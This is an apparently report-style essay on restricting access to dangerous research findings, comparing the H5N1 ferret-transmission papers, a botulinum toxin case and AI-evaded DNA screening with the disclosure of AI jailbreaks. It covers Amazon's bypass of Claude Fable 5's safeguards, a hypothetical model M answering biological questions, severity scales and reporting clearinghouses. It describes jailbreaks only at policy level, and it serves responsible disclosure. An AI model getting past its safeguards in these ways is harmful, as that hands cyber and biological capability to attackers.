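By February 2013, the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases of H5N1 bird flu, of which 364 (59%) were fatal. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry, and until 2011 nobody knew whether it could spread easily between mammals. That year, two groups with American government funding showed that it could, each producing a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led the group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

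Fouchier's virus was more worrying than Kawaoka's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, Kawaoka's group used a hybrid based on the 2009 pandemic flu virus. It didn't kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's group altered H5N1 itself. Kawaoka submitted his paper to the British journal *Nature* and Fouchier submitted his to the American journal *Science*, so each manuscript had to cross a border.

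The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of scientists, lawyers and public health experts, whether the papers should be published. NIH announced the board's answer on 20 December 2011 in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research*. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the "methodological and other details" that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government would set up secure access to those details for people with a legitimate need.

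*Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012), by the board's acting chair, says that the members all opposed full publication but disagreed over whether redacted papers were the right alternative. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records that the journals' editors would consider redaction only if flu researchers and the laboratories that watch for new strains could get the full results. Redaction therefore depended on a distribution system that didn't yet exist.

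On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers suspended experiments of this type for 60 days to allow an international discussion, a step that NIH (2012) welcomed. They later extended the pause, which lasted until January 2013.

### The WHO meeting

In February 2012 the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including both lead researchers, editors from both journals and officials from the agency that had funded the work. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of each paper. Their report, included in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), lists the issues that anyone setting up a system of restricted access would have to settle: who would qualify for access, who would govern the system, how to send the details securely, and whether the details would stay confidential afterwards.

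The group concluded that nobody could answer those questions quickly. The recipients would be spread across many countries with different laws, and health officials wanted the results soon. The group called redaction "not viable" for these two papers, though it thought a mechanism for it might be necessary in future. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that Keim and Anthony Fauci, who ran the agency that had funded the studies, did not support the call for full publication.

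Some participants also argued that redaction would protect little, because the methods weren't new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. This is in tension with the argument that health laboratories urgently needed the missing parts, since a laboratory with the right expertise could have worked them out too. Both can be true if a determined attacker would spend months on the task and a busy surveillance laboratory wouldn't. In that case, redaction would hinder defenders more than attackers, which is a stronger argument against it than either point alone.

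### Why the board reversed itself

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side.

The majority no longer thought the papers would quickly enable misuse. One of the researchers had clarified that the airborne virus killed ferrets only when scientists put it directly into the animals' airways. The majority therefore doubted that the papers described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread by air, and it wanted the papers to leave out anything that would help someone make one. Unpublished data from the field also suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials judge which strains in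 birds were dangerous.

Withholding the results could also have harmed international relations. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, countries share samples of flu viruses and receive some of the benefits from research on them. A country that had supplied samples might stop doing so if the United States kept the results from it.

Keim told senators that a classified briefing had "a great effect" on board members' decisions. Intelligence officials told the board that publishing the papers would add little to the risk of misuse, while withholding them could damage fragile agreements on flu. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 112-535*, members had to take these claims largely on faith, because the supporting evidence was classified at a higher level than the briefing.

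Another board member, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale, emphasised the loss of the middle option. In GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), he recalled that in the autumn the government had led the board to expect a way of sharing the details with people who needed them. In March, officials told members that legal and security obstacles had ruled this out. The board's later report is less definite. It states that officials had not yet found a mechanism but were still looking, so even on this account members could not count on one when they voted.

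This makes the 12 to 6 vote hard to interpret. A member might have preferred redaction with restricted access, then full publication, then complete suppression. That member would have voted for redaction in 2011 and for publication in March 2012 without coming to think the research was safer. The clarifications and the briefing probably changed some minds, but the board never ranked its reasons, and Keim thought the split showed that members still saw great potential for misuse.

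### The dissenters

The six members who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper thought its data were "immediately and directly enabling". They also read the evidence on lethality differently, because the modified virus seemed to them as dangerous as the H5N1 it came from, which was already known to kill people.

They also expected surveillance to help less, because the existing system couldn't detect a highly transmissible strain in time to stop it, and viruses in nature might evolve differently than they had in the laboratory. Officials who concentrated on the published mutations might then miss more important ones.

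Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, made a similar case to the Senate. He said that surveillance programmes analysed few genetic sequences promptly, and that infected flocks were culled whatever mutations the virus had. Against this he set the possible harm. Seasonal flu infects 10% to 20% of the world each year. In a population of seven billion, a virus that spread as widely and killed 60% of those infected would kill 420 million to 840 million people. Even if it were a hundred times less lethal, it would kill at least four million.

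Fauci replied that research often proves useful as knowledge gradually accumulates, so a lack of immediate benefit was no reason to suppress it. Inglesby agreed about research in general, but he had seen no convincing evidence that health officials urgently needed these results, as supporters of publication had argued.

One of the six, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, criticized the process in a letter leaked to *Nature*. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* quotes him as writing that officials had designed the meeting "to produce the outcome that occurred". The speakers included scientists who did this kind of research but nobody who did frontline surveillance. Osterholm also called the security briefing incomplete and useless.

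Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, replied that members had seen a draft agenda in advance and that she could find no comments on it from Osterholm, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Osterholm said he had proposed disinterested experts whom officials didn't invite. Keim conceded that the witness list was biased, but thought experienced scientists could allow for that. His defence is reasonable for the virology, which members questioned Fouchier about for more than two hours, but not for the briefing, because members couldn't examine the evidence behind it.

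Osterholm's most lasting objection was that dropping restricted access had only "kicked the can down the road". He had heard at the meeting that Fouchier already had another result that would raise the same problem. The board's majority and minority both saw a critical need for a way to share sensitive findings selectively, and the board urged the government to build one quickly.

### How the law obstructed selective sharing

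Export-control law restricts the transfer abroad of goods and information that could help someone make weapons. In the United States, basic research is normally exempt, but scientists who agree to restrict access to their results lose the exemption, whatever their reason. When Fouchier and Kawaoka reluctantly accepted redaction, American and Dutch controls both took effect, and neither scientist could freely discuss the details with colleagues abroad.

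Precautions against misuse had thus made it harder to inform the people who were still meant to receive the details. For the board's March meeting, both governments had to issue licences before foreign experts could read the manuscripts. The experts read paper copies, which they had to return. American rules also treat sharing controlled information with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a laboratory in Wisconsin might need a licence to brief one of its own foreign staff. Breaking the rules can lead to fines or imprisonment.

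Freedom-of-information law can prevent a government agency from sharing details with only the people it approves. The American statute lets anyone request records that a federal agency holds, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Classified information is exempt, but American policy since the 1980s has been that basic research should be either classified or unrestricted. An agency that stored unclassified flu data for approved scientists would have needed another exemption to refuse anyone else who requested them. If it had classified the data, most of the world's flu researchers could not have seen them.

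The Congressional Research Service also notes that somebody would have to pay for and run the system, check new applicants as people changed jobs, and punish recipients who passed the details on. It suggests that enough federal investment might overcome these problems, since the government already checks scientists who work with the most dangerous pathogens. There wasn't time to set up such a system for the two flu papers.

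### The Dutch licence

In April the American government accepted the board's advice. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, noted that the Dutch government was still reviewing Fouchier's work. The Dutch controls still barred Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science* without a licence.

The Dutch government had a reason to act before Fouchier submitted his manuscript to *Science*. Once the journal had it, he explained, the US First Amendment would give the journal a right to publish it. He and his lawyers believed that his work was basic research and therefore exempt from the licence requirement. The Scientist's *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* reported that he considered defying the government, but he applied for the licence under protest and received it in late April. *Nature* had published Kawaoka's paper by early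 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that the government had been entitled to require an export licence for Fouchier's paper, and in 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds. The paper came out only a few weeks late, but the dispute left scientists unsure whether a government could treat an ordinary journal submission as an export.

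### Botulinum toxin in 2013

The next prominent case avoided the distribution problem by limiting the secret to very few people. In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported an apparently new type of botulinum toxin, found in a sample from a sick infant. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and Barash and Arnon's tests suggested that existing antitoxins didn't work well against this one. They published the discovery but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until a treatment was available.

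This rule was clearer than the bird flu board's. It tied the secrecy to a specific danger, the lack of a treatment, so the secrecy could end once a treatment existed. In its November 2012 report, the board had listed four features that might justify restricting a finding: the potential for substantial harm, a danger in the near future, a lack of good countermeasures, and little need for further information or rare skills. An effective antitoxin would be a good countermeasure, so the third feature would no longer apply.

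The secrecy ended sooner than expected, when scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the strain's genome in late 2014. In 2015 government scientists reported that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. An error in the case for secrecy can last longer when few people can examine the withheld information. Here, the reason for withholding the sequence had rested on a mistake, or at least on incomplete tests, and other laboratories could discover this only after they obtained the strain.

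### DNA screening in 2025

A paper in *Science* in October 2025 came much closer to the system the board had wanted. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, from Microsoft and several biosecurity organisations, studied the software that DNA suppliers use to detect dangerous orders. They used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants whose genetic sequences looked unlike the originals. Some screening programs missed many of them. The team did not make any of the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have worked.

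The researchers handled the weakness much as software researchers handle a flaw. Beginning in 2023, they privately told the people responsible for the screening programs and helped them develop patches before publishing. The patched programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to remain harmful. The paper describes the weakness and the repair but omits the sequences and some of the code.

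The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva, holds the omitted material. Researchers who want it must state who they are, where they work and how they intend to use it, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Microsoft funded the arrangement to run indefinitely. IBBIS can release material that stops being dangerous, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

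| | Bird flu, 2011–12 | Botulinum toxin, 2013 | DNA screening, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld material | Methods and mutations | Genetic sequence | Protein variants and some code |
| Holder | Nobody chosen | The laboratory that found it | IBBIS |
| Who could apply | People with a legitimate need, never defined | No public application process | Researchers who pass an expert review |
| Planned duration | Undecided | Until a treatment existed | Indefinite, with release possible |
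| What happened | Full publication in 2012 | Publication about a year later | *Science* accepted the arrangement |

The 2025 arrangement avoided several of the earlier obstacles. A private organisation holds the data, so nobody can request them under the US Freedom of Information Act. The small number of software developers and DNA suppliers who most needed the details had them before publication. The researchers also planned the arrangement before the paper appeared, whereas officials in 2012 were still trying to devise one while two finished manuscripts were on hold.

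The IBBIS arrangement still depends on trust, because IBBIS must judge whether an applicant's stated purpose is genuine and can't use a signed agreement to get back a file that someone has already copied. Scientists without a well-known employer may also find it harder to get approved. SecureBio has a simpler arrangement, in which it gives BioTIER's prompts to developers and verified researchers who ask. Neither arrangement has run long enough to show how often approved recipients leak the material.

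### American policy on dual-use research

The bird flu dispute led to a March 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. Keim regretted that the board had seen the papers only when they were nearly ready for publication. The policy required federal agencies to look for dual-use research at the start. They reviewed projects that involved listed pathogens and seven types of experiment, then agreed with the researchers on how to limit the risks. If those measures weren't enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it.

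The first review suggests that the problem is rare. NIH examined 381 outside projects and 404 of its own, and judged ten of the outside projects and none of its own to be of concern. Seven of the ten involved influenza. But the policy covered only federally funded research, and the government paid for only about 53% of the country's basic research. The Congressional Research Service also warned that if an agency required a security review before publication, the research could lose its exemption from export controls, the same problem the flu papers had run into.

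The White House science office issued a broader policy in May 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. It encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could help design dangerous pathogens. The day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that called for the policy to be revised or replaced within 120 days. Until the new policy was ready, the order also paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The 120 days ran out in September 2025 without a replacement.

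A year later, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) still described the laws and agencies that oversee high-risk research as a patchwork. AI developers consulted federal officials about biological risks voluntarily, and Inglesby, by then at Johns Hopkins University, was among those who wanted the government to review the most powerful models. M is a chatbot, not a listed pathogen, so the rules written for laboratories give an evaluator little guidance on what to do with its 40 answers.

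### How far the comparison with AI holds

The biggest difference between a jailbreak and a method for changing a virus is how long the details stay dangerous. The virus method works as well ten years after publication as it did on the first day. A jailbreak for a hosted model may stop working when the developer adds a filter, so its details need to stay secret only until then. Suppose 30 recipients each have a 1% chance a year of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is about 7% over 90 days, 26% over a year and 78% over five years. Restricting access could therefore keep a jailbreak secret for long enough, even if the same restrictions would eventually fail for a virus method.

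M's answers and any jailbreak for an open-weight model are more like the flu papers, because no repair makes them safe to release. An evaluator should assume that they will eventually leak if shared widely, and should give them to as few people as possible.

The details of M's weakness need to reach only its developer, a few independent experts and any other developer whose model has the same weakness, whereas the flu details would have had to reach surveillance laboratories and vaccine researchers around the world. The evaluator can often name all these recipients in advance, as the DNA-screening researchers could. The 2012 failure is therefore weaker evidence against restricting access to AI findings than it first appears.

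The argument that experts could reconstruct the withheld details applies mainly when M answers plainly worded requests. In that case, a committee that checked applicants for access to them would protect almost nothing.

An evaluator in the United States who shares detailed biological answers with a foreign expert, even on condition that they stay secret, could face the same export rules that restricted Fouchier and Kawaoka. Publishing a named model's failure rate shouldn't raise that problem, because the rate doesn't reveal the answers. An evaluator who plans to use foreign reviewers should take legal advice before sending them the answers, because getting an export licence could take longer than the embargo lasts.

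The flu papers also had to pass through journals, whose editors held them back for months while others debated. The journals were a weaker safeguard than they seemed because the editors waited voluntarily, the government had no power over them, and health officials had earlier tried and failed to discourage a journal from publishing. *Nature* has since ruled out redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers, while the editors of *Science* supported a system for doing so. Scientists also discuss unpublished results at conferences, and a journal in another country might accept a paper that an American one had declined.

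AI testing has even fewer checkpoints. An independent user who finds a jailbreak can post it within minutes, with no editor, funder or licensing office involved. Restricted access will work only if that person chooses it, so someone has to offer a recipient who answers promptly and a condition for ending the secrecy. An anonymous tester has much less reason to wait than Fouchier and Kawaoka, who had careers and funding at stake and agreed to wait for a system that was never set up.

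## Who should judge severity and decide what is released

Anyone who withholds part of a finding has to judge how dangerous it is. For the bird flu papers, the American government could ask a standing advisory board, the NSABB. When officials learned in June 2026 of a weakness in the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, they had no such board and no agreed scale of severity. They and Anthropic reached opposite conclusions, and customers everywhere lost access to the model for nearly three weeks.

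### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with the company's strongest safeguards to date, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company, the American and British governments and private testers had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

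Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials that had been arranged about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he was worried about every leading developer's models.

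That account comes from people familiar with Amazon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate warning, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. In both accounts, Anthropic had at most two days to respond before the government found out.

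The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. Shortly after 5 p.m. the Commerce Department sent an order under export-control law. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, even one inside the United States, access to either model without the government's approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

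On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### How serious Amazon's finding was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic called this a narrow finding because weaker models could do the same. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

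This is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because tasks every model can do don't show what the strongest would do with harder ones. Anthropic says the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, and none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Anthropic was well placed to check this, but outsiders would need Amazon's report, or further tests with harder tasks, to confirm it.

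Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. She considered the model's behaviour ordinary defensive work and the order misguided. Her view warrants some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

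Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would make the model worse at defence. She seems to have been wrong about the fix, if Anthropic's 99% figure is right. But the new classifier blocks more legitimate work, so she seems to have been right about the downside.

More than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their letter as saying there was no "real risk to justify it". Their opinion is more useful on what defenders had lost than on the finding itself. Moussouris, who signed an open letter making the same request, wrote that her colleagues in the industry hadn't yet read the report.

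The government's case is known mainly from anonymous officials. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as threats to national security, because none had reached the level of Mythos. Much of the disagreement probably arose because officials were thinking about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic was assessing what one technique had drawn out of it. Both concerns are reasonable, but a finding that is trivial by Anthropic's measure can still be alarming by the officials' measure.

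Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic at first refused to act because it didn't consider the issue real. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter. Relations were already poor. Anthropic had fought the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and officials were angry that it had given Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. So Amazon's finding may have prompted the order without being the only reason for it.

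According to Anthropic, researchers from CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. FAR.AI's July leaderboard placed Fable 5 among the two hardest models to break, but it can't show whether the old safeguards were adequate because FAR.AI published it after Anthropic had added the new classifier.

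### A scale for grading jailbreaks

After the controls were lifted, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to find its level.

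| Criterion | What the assessor asks | What produces a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Scanners or weaker models can already do the same |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts |
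| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and records CJS-0, however easy or widely known the jailbreak is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous answer, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, or a weakness that becomes worse in combination with others and makes them worse too.

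Adding the scores can hide important differences. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability totals 6, as does one that scores 1, 2, 2 and 1. The first gives expert help to the few people able to use it, while the second gives a little help to many. Both would start at the same level, and only the assessor's discretion could separate them.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021, to show how existing tools affect a jailbreak's grade. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model then and it had found Log4Shell when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, because the flaw would have given attackers a way into a huge number of computers. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to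 CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. A grade therefore needs a date, and an evaluator who waits six months to publish should grade the finding again.

This is a sensible way to decide how urgently to act on one jailbreak, but a poor way to decide whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. For example, a biological version of the scale might be applied to model M. If M's 40 questions resembled BioTIER's dangerous prompts, anyone could get answers to about 38 of them from DeepSeek-V3.1. If those answers were as good as M's, M's weakness would add almost nothing to what misusers could already do. Every developer could excuse weak safeguards by pointing to the most permissive model on the market, so none would have to improve them.

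Under the discoverability criterion, a finding that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero, and a published one gets full marks. An evaluator who responsibly keeps a finding secret therefore lowers its grade, and perhaps the priority the developer gives to fixing it. Assessors could avoid this by recording two grades, one for the finding as it stands and one for how severe it would be if the technique leaked.

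The criteria would also need to change for biology. Anthropic's scale gives most weight to output that speeds up experts, and measures the effort needed to turn a jailbreak into a running attack. A biological attack requires laboratory work that no prompt can replace, and helping a novice reach an expert's level might matter more than helping the expert. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to agree on scales for other catastrophic risks, and name BioTIER as one standard to draw on.

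Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with CVSS, the usual scoring system for software flaws, and with two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. SSVC gives different parties different advice about the same flaw, depending on what each can do about it. A system like SSVC would suit AI because a jailbreak may be serious enough to need an immediate filter but not to justify withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people. The draft CJS scale also lacks guidance on when an evaluator should publish at each level.

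By November the Frontier Model Forum had also proposed a rating system. It grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

A shared scale wouldn't necessarily have prevented the June dispute. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding had no capability gain and would have been CJS-0. An official who suspected that the technique would work on harder tasks would have scored it higher. The scale would have helped by showing that they needed to test the technique on harder tasks, but somebody would still have had to run the test and choose the score.

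### Who could decide

Four parties could judge how severe a weakness is and decide what the public learns about it. Each has information the others lack and an incentive that could bias its judgment.

| Decider | What it knows best | Its interests | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The method, the requests and the answers | Credit, payment and future work | Exaggeration if it gains from attention; understatement if it depends on the developer |
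| Developer | Its safeguards, its users' behaviour and the cost of a repair | Sales and reputation | Understatement |
| Government | Intelligence about attackers | Security, but also politics | Drastic action on some findings and neglect of others |
| Independent clearinghouse | Reports about many developers' models | Continued cooperation and funding | Slow grading, or grades that developers find comfortable |

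**Evaluators** know most about the finding but can't see the developer's monitoring or learn how many people have already used the weakness. Their interests are sometimes hard to judge. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose if Fable 5 failed, but it also sells its own AI models. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls. An evaluator who tells a government about a weakness loses much of their control over what happens next.

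**Developers** can rerun a test within hours and compare the results with those of other models, as Anthropic did, but they also benefit from a low severity grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that developers will go on grading reports for now, and suggest checks. A developer would publish its grading rules in enough detail for a specialist to apply them. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule that expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include each such decision in published statistics. A developer that regularly overruled the experts would damage its reputation.

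**Governments** may have intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model, and only they can force a company to act. But that power can be blunt. The Fable 5 order took a leading defensive tool away from people trying to patch software before attackers reached it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because the export-control powers it relied on were never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Governments can also do too little. Nearly three years after Esvelt's demonstration at the White House, ChatGPT was still discussing details of the same virus.

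A government that overreacts may also discourage developers from cooperating. One legal expert asked Bloomberg Government why any developer would volunteer for government testing if it thought the results were inaccurate and could lead to such drastic action. Anthropic, however, publicly promised to cooperate more. It said it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models, let them test its safeguards before release, and tell them when it found a significant jailbreak. It may have had little choice while it was negotiating for the return of its models, so this doesn't show that other developers would do the same.

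In its June statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That request is reasonable, even though a company facing such an order has an interest in asking for more procedure. Officials could have given Anthropic a written account of the technique, the harm they feared and the test that would satisfy them, without publishing it.

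### The clearinghouse proposal

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed in August 2026 would follow CERT/CC's model and do four jobs:

- **Receive reports** all year round from users and researchers, after checking who they are and agreeing limited confidentiality terms with them.
- **Grade each report** on a standard scale, with outside specialists checking whether the harmful answers would work.
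- **Coordinate the repair**, by telling every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix.
- **Pay and credit the finder** once the embargo ends, and publish how many jailbreaks it receives, how severe they are and how long each model takes to fix.

Paying researchers matters for safety as well as fairness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an earlier warning from Anthropic that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid ways to report it.

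A clearinghouse would have been useful in June if it had worked quickly. Amazon could have sent it the report on the day of the discovery, and specialists could have tried the technique on harder tasks. Officials would then have received a grade from someone other than Anthropic. But the government acted the day after it heard from Amazon, so a grade that took two weeks would have come too late. Telling officials at once, as the proposal requires, might have started the same argument earlier. The clearinghouse would need staff who could give a provisional grade within a day. Even then, it couldn't stop a government that distrusted its grade from acting.

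The clearinghouse would find it difficult to stay independent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect the participating developers to pay for the bounties and help write the grading scale. Developers that disliked their grades could threaten to leave, so the clearinghouse might start to grade leniently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for companies that would audit AI developers. It suggests standard contracts, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and industry. It also proposes a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. A clearinghouse could adopt all three, and funding from governments or charities would make it less dependent on the developers.

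The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, the industry's existing private channel, covers only six companies, which the Forum's executive director listed as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which has been slow to answer reports, isn't on the list, so it might not receive a warning sent through the Forum.

None of these bodies should make the whole decision. An independent clearinghouse is the best choice for grading a disputed finding because it has less to gain from a particular answer. The developer has to choose the repair because it knows how its safeguards work. The evaluator should keep the right to publish M's name, the failure rate and the clearinghouse's grade when the embargo ends. Without that right, the clearinghouse would become another way to suppress findings. A government should be able to stop the release or sale of a model, but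 only if it gives written reasons that the developer can answer.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is a demonstration that already does a small part of what a clearinghouse would do. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing systems for reporting problems with AI. Only three let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports.

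FLARE-AI draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including several large developers. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted detail. If a report names only "Claude", for example, an engineer still needs to know the version, the settings and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product. FLARE-AI therefore has six required fields and shows up to 30 if they are relevant to the case.

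The main advantage of the tool described in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) is that one form can produce a report for many recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that reporting a single flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more. The tool suggests developers, coordinators and databases based on the report's contents, and the person reporting chooses among them. But at launch it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Anyone who needs to reach another developer has to download the report and send it themselves.

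According to Carnegie Mellon University, where CERT/CC is based, FLARE-AI passes reports to CERT/CC, whose specialists review each one and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw an official identifier and publish a note about it. CERT/CC therefore decides which reports deserve action. It has decades of experience with software, but biologists are needed to judge whether M's 40 answers would help someone make a pathogen.

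The evaluator of M should leave the jailbreak and the answers out of such a form and send them separately to the recipients who need them, because wide sharing makes leaks more likely. FLARE-AI already does not accept child sexual abuse images and instead directs people reporting them to the proper authorities. A similar rule for detailed biological instructions would keep them from reaching a dozen recipients.

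### What the law requires and whom it protects

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the stronger of two recent sets of rules on outside findings. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to these models after release, and to publish the criteria for choosing them. If new evidence seriously undermines a developer's argument that a model's risks are acceptable, the developer has to update the model report it gives the EU's AI Office.

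Signatories to the code also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing their models or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's published disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication for more than 30 working days after the developer learns of the finding, unless exceptional circumstances require longer.

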